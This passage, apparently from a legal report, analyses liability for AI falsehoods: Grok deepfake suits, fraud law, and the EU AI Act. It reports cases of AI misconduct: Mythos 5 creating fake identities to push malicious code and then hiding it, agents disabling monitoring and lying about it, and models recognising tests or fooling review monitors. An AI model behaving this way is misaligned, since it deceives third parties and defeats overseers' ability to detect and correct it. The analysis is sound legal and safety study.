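If the company suspended accounts after five refusals, the chance would fall to about 5% per account. The user could open more accounts, as xAI says Harwood did, so a careful company might also have to check identities. A court deciding whether xAI's safeguards were reasonable should therefore look at what happened after a refusal as well as how often Grok refused.

xAI says that it has suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the American clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. These figures suggest that it enforces its rules, but they also make it hard for xAI to describe this kind of misuse as rare.

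The contract claim has a weakness too, because Harwood could argue that he had inadequate notice of Grok's terms. On 13 August 2026, in *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a California federal judge refused to enforce the terms against a user who was suing over privacy. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* reports that she held that neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen had given him conspicuous enough notice. Whether Harwood's argument succeeds would depend on what he saw when he opened his accounts. Even if xAI wins, the contract claim would compensate xAI, not the people whose photographs he allegedly used.

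A court could also rule against Harwood without contradicting a ruling against xAI in another case, because a user and a developer can both be liable for the same image. Starbuck's lawsuit against Google is different because the person accused of wrongdoing is also the claimant. Google alleges that Starbuck induced the outputs he is suing over.

### Laws aimed at fabricated content

Legislators have passed or proposed several laws for this kind of falsehood, but these laws bind different people.

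| Law | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US, 2025), criminal part | Anyone who knowingly publishes, or threatens to publish, an intimate image of someone without consent, including a realistic fake |
| Take It Down Act, removal part | Platforms for user content, which since May 2026 must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request |
| DEFIANCE Act (US bill, passed by the Senate in January 2026) | People who knowingly produce, distribute or solicit and receive such fakes |
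| Minnesota's election deepfake law | Users who spread political deepfakes, but not the platform, according to FindLaw |
| Minnesota's "nudify" law | Companies that offer the tools |

The criminal part of the Take It Down Act covers publication and threats, although Baldocchi describes the Act as punishing people who use AI to create these images. Someone who makes a fake image of an adult and shows it to nobody does not violate it. The Act also covers only fakes that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic image. xAI's argument in London, that viewers would see the images as artificial, could therefore also matter in an American prosecution.

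The criminal part would be awkward to apply to Grok's public replies because the user asked for the image, Grok's account posted it, and perhaps no employee knew. A prosecutor could more easily show that the user acted knowingly than that xAI did. The removal part avoids this problem because the platform learns of the image from the victim's request. But it would not cover a standalone image generator that hosts no user posts, and the Act gives victims no damages. The DEFIANCE bill would let them recover $150,000 to $250,000, mainly from the people who ordered or spread the fake.

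Minnesota's "nudify" law and the EU's new ban on "nudification" apps both apply directly to the companies that provide the tools. xAI has sued to block the Minnesota law. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) opposes such apps but criticises the law as too broadly drafted. According to its headline, the judge responded to xAI's claim of urgency by asking why the company had waited three months to sue.

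None of these laws would help Doe, because a fake report of an embezzlement conviction is neither an intimate image nor election material. Her claim against the chatbot's developer or operator would depend on ordinary tort law.

### Dividing responsibility between user and developer

A court can hold both the user and the company liable. Juries in many American states can assign each a percentage of the fault, although the rules for deliberate wrongdoing vary. The company's share should depend on how faithfully the output followed the instruction, whether the company could foresee the misuse, what safeguards it had, how it marketed the model and who published the result.

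If the chatbot wrote only what Doe's colleague ordered, he bears most of the responsibility. But suppose he asked for a report of her conviction and the model added that she had faked her accounting qualification. The addition is a model error within a user-directed fabrication, because he didn't ask for it. Doe would have a better claim against the company over the addition than over the rest of the report, although the colleague would still be liable for posting both.

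Foreseeability matters because American law often excuses a careless defendant if someone else's deliberate wrong came between the carelessness and the injury, unless the defendant was careless in ignoring the risk of that wrong. In a January 2026 letter, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) urged regulators not to treat Grok's images as an "AI gone rogue" and blamed foreseeable choices by people at xAI. Nothing in the Grok suits described here suggests that the model was pursuing a goal of its own, so the letter is right to reject that description. It is harder to say whether xAI foresaw the problem before late December, but by the end of January it had received a joint letter from 35 attorneys general.

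Notice about a particular victim, as in Keene's complaints to Google, is stronger evidence than knowledge that some users will misbehave. But St. Clair's alleged objection to Grok doesn't prove that any employee read it, and Grok's promise to stop may not bind xAI, just as the Hangzhou chatbot's promise didn't bind its developer. A complaint through X's reporting system would be better evidence of what the company knew.

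How much a safeguard should count depends on how hard it is to defeat and how much lawful use a stricter one would prevent. Claims Journal reports that Reuters still obtained sexualised images from Grok in early February, after xAI's new restrictions, even when it told Grok that the people shown had not consented. A company whose chatbot produces the images despite such a warning can't plausibly blame a cunning user. A chatbot that refused every false story about a real person would also refuse satire and the comic story about Doe in prison, whereas refusing to make sexualised images of real people would prevent much less lawful use. Courts could therefore reasonably expect stricter safeguards for those images than for invented news reports.

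Marketing should count against a developer to the extent that the advertised use matches the harmful one. According to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*, the attorneys general who wrote to xAI noted that it had marketed Grok's permissiveness. That is evidence that xAI wanted adult content, but weaker evidence that it wanted images of people who had not consented. An advertisement showing an edited photograph of a real stranger would be far stronger evidence of the latter.

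Most chatbots give their output to one user, who decides whether anyone else sees it. Grok's account published many of its images itself, so xAI cannot say that it merely supplied a tool and the user did the rest. Three of the plaintiffs in the January class action use X and complain of altered images that appeared there. Nobody shared the fourth plaintiff's images on X, so her claim has to depend on Grok's design. Doe's position is closer to the fourth plaintiff's. The chatbot showed the fake report only to her colleague, who already knew it was false, and her reputation suffered only when he posted it.

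## Whose intention counts when the model itself deceives?

Existing law covers operator-directed deception, such as the standing instruction to allege a conviction when talks stall, because the agent only delivers a person's lie, as a letter would. It does not protect the company if the employee who wrote the instruction had never heard of Jane Doe and so did not know that the allegation against her was false. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or is reckless about whether it is true. Someone who orders an accusation in advance, against whoever is on the other side, is at least reckless about whether it is true.

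In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, only that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. In December 2016 the FTC settled with the operators of the dating site Ashley Madison, whom it had accused of using fake profiles of women to sell memberships to men. No court ruled on the accusation, but it would have been no weaker if a chatbot had written the messages from those profiles. Consumers can't sue under Section 5, so a deceived customer has to rely on other law.

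Fraud law is much harder to apply when no person chose the lie. The best-documented example comes from a test that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026.

### The fake accounts in the Mythos 5 test

AISI gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

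In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, after someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Semafor reported that it also told people the code was an innocent mistake. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

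Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone or told it not to. In some runs, a misconfiguration also wrongly ruled out the intended solution. Anthropic said this made the exercise very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules (Constantin, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, 2026). The misconfiguration explains only part of the behaviour, because UK AISI found that the agent also acted this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026).

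On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

Another incident looks more like Doe's. According to Anthropic (2026), after a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a hit piece about him to change his mind. That was coercion, but it was strategic deception only if the agent made claims that contradicted what it represented as true.

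### Did Mythos 5 know that it was deceiving someone?

During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", meaning simulated characters in the exercise. If the model really represented them that way, it resembles an employee who plays a con artist in a training exercise and accidentally phones a real customer. The employee knows his statements are false but doesn't know he is deceiving a real person.

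Even so, the model had invented the identities, so it had the information that they were not independent programmers, regardless of who was reading. Its belief about the maintainer is relevant to a different element of fraud, the intention that a real person act on the lie.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that belief for AISI. They replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

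After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Asking the model in neutral conditions, known as belief elicitation, would therefore suggest that Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was real, while its behaviour fits either the opposite belief or indifference. Järviniemi and colleagues favour "motivated reasoning" as the explanation, meaning that a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They compiled 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which supported the conclusion that he was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant,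 although such files are common in projects run by humans. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial environment, although it really was 2026.

In American law, a defendant is wilfully blind if he believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids learning it (*Global-Tech v. SEB*, 2011). Mythos 5 fits this definition badly because it had the evidence about the maintainer in its summary and set it aside in its reasoning, which is closer to recklessness. But recklessness means disregarding a known risk, and when models attacked in the replays, they mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. The researchers also acknowledge that they relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify.

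### Why fraud law leaves a gap

Doe's firm would face the same problem in a fraud suit. Suppose her partner believes the agent's message about her conviction and accepts $450,000 for a contract when he would otherwise have held out for $500,000. Doe can sue for defamation, but the firm's natural claim is fraud, which protects people who rely on a lie. The firm would have to prove that the statement was false, that the speaker knew this or didn't care, that the speaker intended the firm to act on it, and that the firm reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss.

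The firm has no obvious person to accuse of lying. The agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. The operator's employees may never have read either the message or the background check, and the developer had probably never heard of Doe. English judges have refused to find fraud by combining one person's knowledge with another's innocent statement. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), a homeowner knew about his bungalow's defects and his estate agent innocently misdescribed it to a buyer, and the Court of Appeal held that neither had committed fraud. In the negotiation, perhaps no human even knew the facts, as the homeowner did.

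In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when a program makes a trade. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program made sales at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange argued that the trader must have known there was a mistake. The court looked at the programmer's knowledge, because the program was deterministic and did only what he had programmed it to do. That approach would rarely help Doe's firm, because a language model's developer almost never chooses a particular sentence.

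The gap is mainly limited to cases where the firm has already delivered the goods and nobody was careless, which leaves it without a good claim for damages. American contract law generally lets a party cancel a contract if a material misrepresentation induced them to agree to it, even if the misrepresentation was innocent. The firm could also sue for negligent misrepresentation, the claim Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada, although many American courts restrict that claim between parties who are bargaining against each other.

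### Treating the agent like an employee

If a human negotiator had told the same lie, his employer would usually be liable, because employers are responsible for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if they chose the employees carefully and forbade the conduct. Applied to AI, this rule would make the operator liable for the agent's lie without proof that any human knew about it.

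Ayres and Balkin support holding people responsible for AI agents in this way and note that American law already recognises contracts made by unsupervised software. It would be odd if the operator could keep the lower price its agent negotiated but avoid responsibility for the statement that obtained it.

Even under this analogy, a court would still have to decide whether the agent "knew" that Doe had no conviction, because an employer answers for an employee's fraud only if the employee committed one. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that courts could infer a model's state of mind from outward signs, as they already do for people. One possible rule is that a model knows any information it received as input during the task. Under that rule, the negotiating agent knew that Doe had no conviction if it had opened the background check, but not if it had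 left the file unopened. Gervais and Nay propose a list of factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose.

When deciding whether an employee went beyond the job, American courts usually consider whether the employee was acting at least partly for the employer's benefit. Operators will also argue that an agent that lies has gone beyond its job. But a lie that gets the operator a lower price is for the operator's benefit, and AISI concluded that Mythos 5 acted as it did to complete the task it had been set. Strategic deception therefore fits the employment rule better than a random malfunction would.

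The rule fits developers less well than operators. An operator gives the agent its task and takes the profit, as an employer does. In the AISI test, the employer would have been AISI. A developer is more like the college that trained the employee, and colleges are not liable for their graduates' frauds. A developer has more continuing influence than a college because it can retrain or withdraw the model, but that supports judging how carefully it uses that power rather than treating it as the employer in every deployment.

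### Judging the company by an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin would avoid having courts examine the model's mind. Where the law requires knowledge, recklessness or purpose from a human, they would require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program. They think the best reason to require proof of a guilty mind is to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the speaker had some understanding of how threatening his messages were, because otherwise people might censor themselves. That concern does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and does not fear a lawsuit.

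The company behind the program does fear liability, and might make its model refuse to discuss anyone's criminal record, including real convictions. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts don't excuse a human who defames someone with actual malice merely because listeners might want to hear the statement. That doesn't fully answer the worry that companies would suppress true statements along with false ones. The worry seems serious for a chatbot that answers questions about politicians, but much less so for an agent that haggles over supplies.

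The standard of reasonable care can also impose too little liability. If the operator tested and supervised its agent properly and the agent still lied, Doe's firm would recover nothing, although it would have recovered if an equally careful company's human negotiator had told the same lie. This conflicts with Ayres and Balkin's own principle that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human with an AI agent. They could avoid the conflict by also applying the employment rule, or by relying on their presumption that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. But their essay leaves unclear which of these would apply when everyone was careful and the agent lied anyway.

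### What the developer already knew

A developer that knows its model tends to deceive people has a weaker excuse when the model does so again. In many American states, an owner who knows that a dog is dangerous is liable for the harm it causes without further proof of fault. A developer that learns of an incident involving one copy of a model has also been warned about the others.

Anthropic had some warning before July 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged in its documentation for the earlier Mythos Preview that the most concerning behaviours had appeared only in monitored internal use. However, Anthropic reported in its release documentation for Mythos 5 that its tests had found the model's behaviour "roughly comparable" to that of another model, Opus 4.8.

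AISI later found a large difference between the two. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
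| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Opus 4.8's rate might have been higher if it had not often run out of room to continue. A claimant could argue that careful pre-release tests would have revealed the difference, and Anthropic could answer that its tests show the behaviour was hard to foresee. AISI published the figures on 23 October 2026, so Anthropic can no longer rely on that answer for Mythos 5 in similar tasks, though it may still be able to for a price negotiation. The figures measure attempts to deliver code rather than how often a model lies, and the researchers offer no evidence about how far they apply outside hacking exercises. Doe's lawyers would do better with a test like Abdulhai and colleagues' simulated house sale, which measured deception in conversation.

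If test results count as knowledge in law, developers may prefer to test less. Negligence law reduces that incentive because it also covers what a careful developer would have discovered. A company that never looked for deception in an agent it sold for negotiations would struggle to show that it took reasonable care, especially after AISI published its findings.

Knowing about a tendency doesn't tell a jury what the developer should have done about it. The low rates for newer Anthropic models look like evidence of care, but Mythos 5.1's 0.3% was one run in 300, and Opus 5.5's zero also came from 300 runs. If Opus 5.5's true rate were 1% and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no attempt would still be about 5%:

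0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

More importantly, the newer models often suspected that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell how far the newer models had improved and how far they had only recognised the test. A developer could use these results to show that it had tested its model, but they are weaker evidence that the model is safe to use in a real negotiation.

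An operator could also watch its agents more closely. But in a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic found that its system for reviewing activity afterwards would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. If the negotiating agent had written that "Jane Doe" was obviously a fictional name in an exercise, an automated monitor or a hurried employee might have let the message through.

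### Liability without fault

Strict liability would remove the dispute about care, leaving Doe's firm to prove only the false statement, its reliance and its loss. The economic argument for strict liability is that the operator decides how many negotiations to give the agent. If the agent lies in one negotiation in 1,000 and the average loss is $50,000, its lies cost other people an average of $50 per negotiation. An operator that has to pay for those losses will use the agent only where it saves more than $50 per negotiation, whereas one liable only for carelessness can ignore them once it has taken reasonable precautions.

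Judge Cason rejected strict liability in *Walters* because the developer would have to pay no matter how careful it had been. That objection is weaker when the defendant is the operator of a negotiating agent, because the operator gains from the agent's lie, while OpenAI gained nothing from the false summary about Walters. At a minimum, the operator should have to return the $50,000. The objection is stronger for a developer that earned a few cents from the same negotiation and could not see who was on the other side. Strict liability for every loss might lead that developer to stop offering the model for useful work.

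The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a bill that Ayres and Balkin mention, offered a middle course. Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced it in December 2023, but it did not become law. It would have removed the requirement to prove a guilty state of mind for securities law violations involving AI, unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Such a rule would suit the negotiation well if the operator had to prove it had taken those steps, because the operator has the logs and test results and Doe's firm does not.

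### Legal duties for the agent itself

O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents. They call such an agent a "legal actor", which has duties but need not have rights or be a legal person. They compare it to an imaginary knife that can detect an imminent murder and retract its blade. People rightly blame a stabbing on the stabber and not on an ordinary knife, but it would be reasonable to require the imaginary knife to retract its blade. In a critical evaluation of the proposal, Hernandez Delgado (2025, in *The Law-Following AI Framework*) finds a parallel in Spanish law's treatment of entities without legal personality.

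One of their examples is close to Doe's case. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, makes it a deceptive business practice to make a false or misleading written statement in order to obtain property. The human offence requires a guilty state of mind. They suggest a separate version for AI, written "deceptive business practice*", which an agent would commit by making the false statement where a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. The negotiating agent would probably meet that test if it had read the background check, and a court would not have to decide whether it intended anything.

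An agent has no money and cannot go to prison, so if the duty rested on it alone, Doe's firm would have nobody to collect from. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want developers and the people who direct agents to be responsible for ensuring that agents obey the law. They present the idea as a complement to ordinary liability, particularly in government, where legal immunities often protect officials.

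Rajagopalan's historical argument supports keeping a human in that position. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes her as saying that nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. Some AI agents have no identifiable human in that role. She concludes that making agents legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient.

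The Mythos 5 incident raises a more practical doubt, because the model deceived even though Anthropic's published principles for Claude already say, as Semafor notes, that it should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents won't obey the law by default and that it may be hard to make them, so their proposal doesn't depend on agents being obedient now. It would give courts a standard for what the agent should have done, and a company would be at fault for deploying an agent that couldn't meet it.

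### What lawmakers and California have done

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. They can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

In the negotiation, AB 316 would stop the operator from arguing that it is not responsible because the agent acted on its own. The operator could still argue that nobody at the company knew the statement was false, because that argument denies something Doe's firm has to prove in a fraud case and doesn't rely on the agent's autonomy. AB 316 therefore helps most in a negligence suit, where the firm doesn't need to prove knowledge, and does not close the gap in fraud law.

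The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in the US Congress on 4 December 2026, goes further. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer that month. This rule would suit the negotiation, since no person intended the lie. Read literally, it could also cover the recruiter's botched summary, which nobody intended either. Congress would therefore have to decide whether producing a false answer counts as an "action" or whether the rule applies only to agents that do something in the world.

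On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face that July, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The case concerns a break-in, not a false statement, but the state's theory would transfer easily to strategic deception because it depends on what OpenAI should have foreseen and not on what its agents intended. The independent evaluator METR found in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, but the state's theory doesn't require proof of that motive.

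AB 316 should make it hard for OpenAI to blame its agents' autonomy. The company might respond that the statute covers only harm to the plaintiff, and that the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, not the State of California's. It can also still argue that the attack was unforeseeable, but that argument will be harder to make about any later incident because OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot".

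## Where does the EU AI Act draw the lines?

The EU AI Act is a European Union regulation on how companies may build, sell and use AI systems. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect on different dates. The Act works more like product-safety law than defamation law, because authorities can fine a company or make it change its system, sometimes before anyone has suffered harm.

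The Act places most duties on providers and deployers. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the current definitions. A *provider* develops an AI system or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

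The developer of a chatbot is therefore usually a provider, and so is an operator that sells a negotiating service under its own name using someone else's model. A company that uses this service to bargain with Jane Doe's firm is a deployer. So is the recruiter's employer, but the former colleague with a grudge is neither. (The Act also uses "operator" for providers, deployers, importers and distributors alike. Here the word keeps its narrower meaning.)

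The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed some duties and added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people.

| Provision | What it requires | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | No harmful manipulation or deception | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
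| Article 55 | Tests, risk reduction and incident reports | Providers of the most capable models | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 50(1) | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks on AI output | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Article 50(4) | Visible labels on deepfakes and some texts | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
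| Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb) | No "nudification" or child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 15 | Accuracy of high-risk systems | Providers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### Model errors and the duty of accuracy

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their life, and providers must state that level in the instructions. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy rate, because an acceptable error rate for sorting invoices may be unacceptable for diagnosing cancer. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it is intended for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement.

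The Article 15 duty would have applied to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because the technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Tools already on the market by then, including new copies sold later, will have to comply only if the provider changes the design significantly. A company could therefore launch an error-prone hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting Article 15. If public authorities use the tool, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. AI companies replace their models often, so the exemption's reach will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new language model as a significant change of design.

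A specialised candidate-screening tool that made the mistake about Doe would usually be high-risk. Its provider might argue that summarising a judgment is only preparation for a human assessment. The Act exempts such preparatory work unless the system profiles people.

A general chatbot that made the same mistake would probably not be high-risk, because the Act classifies systems by the purpose the provider states in its instructions, advertising and documentation. The recruiter's employer could itself become the provider of a high-risk system if it changed that purpose, for example by making the chatbot its standard way of screening applicants. The Digital Omnibus requires the original provider to help in such cases, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into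 a high-risk one, and a sentence in the instructions could be enough to do this.

The Act contains almost nothing else about the accuracy of general chatbots. A chatbot that discloses it is an AI can comply with Article 50 even if it then falsely calls Doe an embezzler. The GDPR's accuracy principle already applies to such statements, as do national laws like the one behind the Munich order against Google, so for now those laws are more useful to Doe than Article 15.

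### Labels for fabricated content

Article 50 deals with fabricated content mainly by requiring disclosure. Providers must put machine-readable marks in the audio, images, video and text their systems generate. Deployers must add labels that people can see or hear. The European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to notice the label without special tools.

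A voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling appeared on 10 June 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, less than two weeks before these transparency duties began.

The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that resembles something existing and would falsely appear authentic. The fake news report about Doe is text, so it is not a deepfake. A separate rule requires deployers to label AI-written text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission counts law enforcement and the administration of justice among those matters, so the rule might cover a report of a conviction, but Doe's former colleague isn't a deployer. The Commission gives nearly the same example of someone who makes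 deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media, and places that person outside the Act. Such a person would become a deployer if he regularly made money this way.

The provider's mark is therefore the only part of Article 50 that helps Doe against her colleague. The mark shows only that AI wrote the text, so an accurate summary of the court judgment would carry it too. The colleague could probably remove it by rewriting the report in his own words. If the mark remains, it would at least help Doe show that the report came from a chatbot and not from the newspaper it imitates.

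The labelling rule would work better against a business. Suppose a competitor of Doe's firm has an AI write the report and publishes it on a fake news site. The competitor is a deployer and has to label the text as AI-generated, which would defeat the purpose of the forgery. If an employee read the report before publication, the competitor might claim the exemption for text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. That claim should fail, because the Commission expects a reviewer to have relevant knowledge and examine the substance of the text, and an honest review would have stopped publication. A regulator could then fine the competitor for the missing label without proving whom it meant to harm.

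If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A comic film about Doe in prison could probably carry the notice in its opening titles. A twenty-second clip cut from later in the film would lack the notice, and someone who posted it as a private person would have no duty to add one.

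### The ban on "nudification"

The EU AI Act goes beyond labelling for one kind of fabrication. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images of real people or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

The tests for providers and deployers differ. A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended for making such images, or if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such images. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Digital Omnibus, the ban on use does not cover accidental generation.

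Suppose an advertising agency asks an image generator for a swimsuit picture of a real model and the generator removes the swimsuit. The agency has not broken the ban, because it never wanted that image. The provider may have broken it if the error was foreseeable, other users could reproduce it and no adequate safeguard was in place. The case against a deployer can therefore depend on whether the image was a model error or a user-directed fabrication, while a provider has to guard against both.

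xAI's defence in the Grok lawsuits, that users generated the images, would not work well against the provider test, which expressly includes foreseeable misuse. However, the ban doesn't apply to the images from the winter of 2025–26, because it started too late.

It is harder to say how good the safeguards must be. The article containing the ban requires measures that "reliably prevent" the images, while the recitals accept measures that "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood and match the state of the art. A filter that stops 99% of forbidden requests might satisfy the recitals but not the article, because a persistent user may still get past it. The article is the binding part. It also requires providers to correct misuse that they observe or that someone reports, so a provider that lets the same account keep trying would be in a weak position under either standard.

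The ban covers only realistic depictions, but the recitals define realism by whether the person's face, voice or body seems credible, not by the setting. A believable nude image of a politician standing on the moon would count as realistic. xAI's argument in London, that viewers would recognise Grok's pictures as implausible, may therefore be less useful under the Act. A realistic edit that puts a stranger in a bikini usually falls outside the ban if it doesn't reveal intimate parts or depict sexual activity.

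The Act also leaves a large gap on the users' side. The ban on use applies to deployers, and a teenager who uses AI to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image for fun is not a deployer. His conduct is a matter for national criminal law, but the Act can still apply to the company that offered him the tool.

### What counts as deception

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that deploy subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. The Commission's first proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According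 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones.

In its guidelines of 4 February 2025, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the Commission reads "purposefully" more loosely than its ordinary meaning, which requires that somebody meant to manipulate or deceive. The Commission applies the word only to manipulative techniques and treats deceptive ones as a separate category. Even a manipulative technique need only be "objectively" aimed at influencing people in a way that undermines their free choice.

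A system can therefore break the rule with a technique that no human intended. The Commission explains that an AI system may learn to deceive simply because deception improves its performance on its task, which describes Doe's negotiating agent well. The Commission also gives the example of a system that recognises when it is being evaluated, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards.

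The words "objective or effect" have a similar result. The objective can belong to the provider, the deployer or the system, and if none of them had such an objective, the effect alone can be enough. The guidelines describe a wellbeing chatbot that encourages users to exercise without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice and suffer heart attacks, and took no suitable precautions, the prohibition applies even if the provider wanted to keep them healthy.

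Physical, psychological, financial and economic harm all count. The Commission judges whether harm is significant by its severity, the number and vulnerability of the people affected, and whether it lasts or can be undone. A regulator might not consider the $50,000 that Doe's firm lost in the negotiation significant. But if the agent lies in one negotiation in 1,000 and the service handles 100,000 a year, about 100 firms lose a total of $5 million every year. The regulator would be right to consider the whole service, because Article 5 prohibits systems and their use rather than individual messages.

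The operator could reasonably reply that the Commission wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly, because they carry the highest fines, and that it considers whether the company could have foreseen the harm and took appropriate measures against it. The rule therefore resembles negligence, and doesn't require anyone to have intended the lie. A company that tested and supervised its agent properly has a fair chance of escaping the prohibition, but an operator that wrote the lie into the agent's instructions has almost no chance.

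If the agent exchanged messages directly with Doe's partner, Article 50(1) also required its provider to ensure the partner knew he was dealing with AI, unless that was obvious. Knowing this might have made him check the accusation. The duty would not have applied if he had used his own agent, because it doesn't cover communication between machines.

### Hallucinations and learned deception

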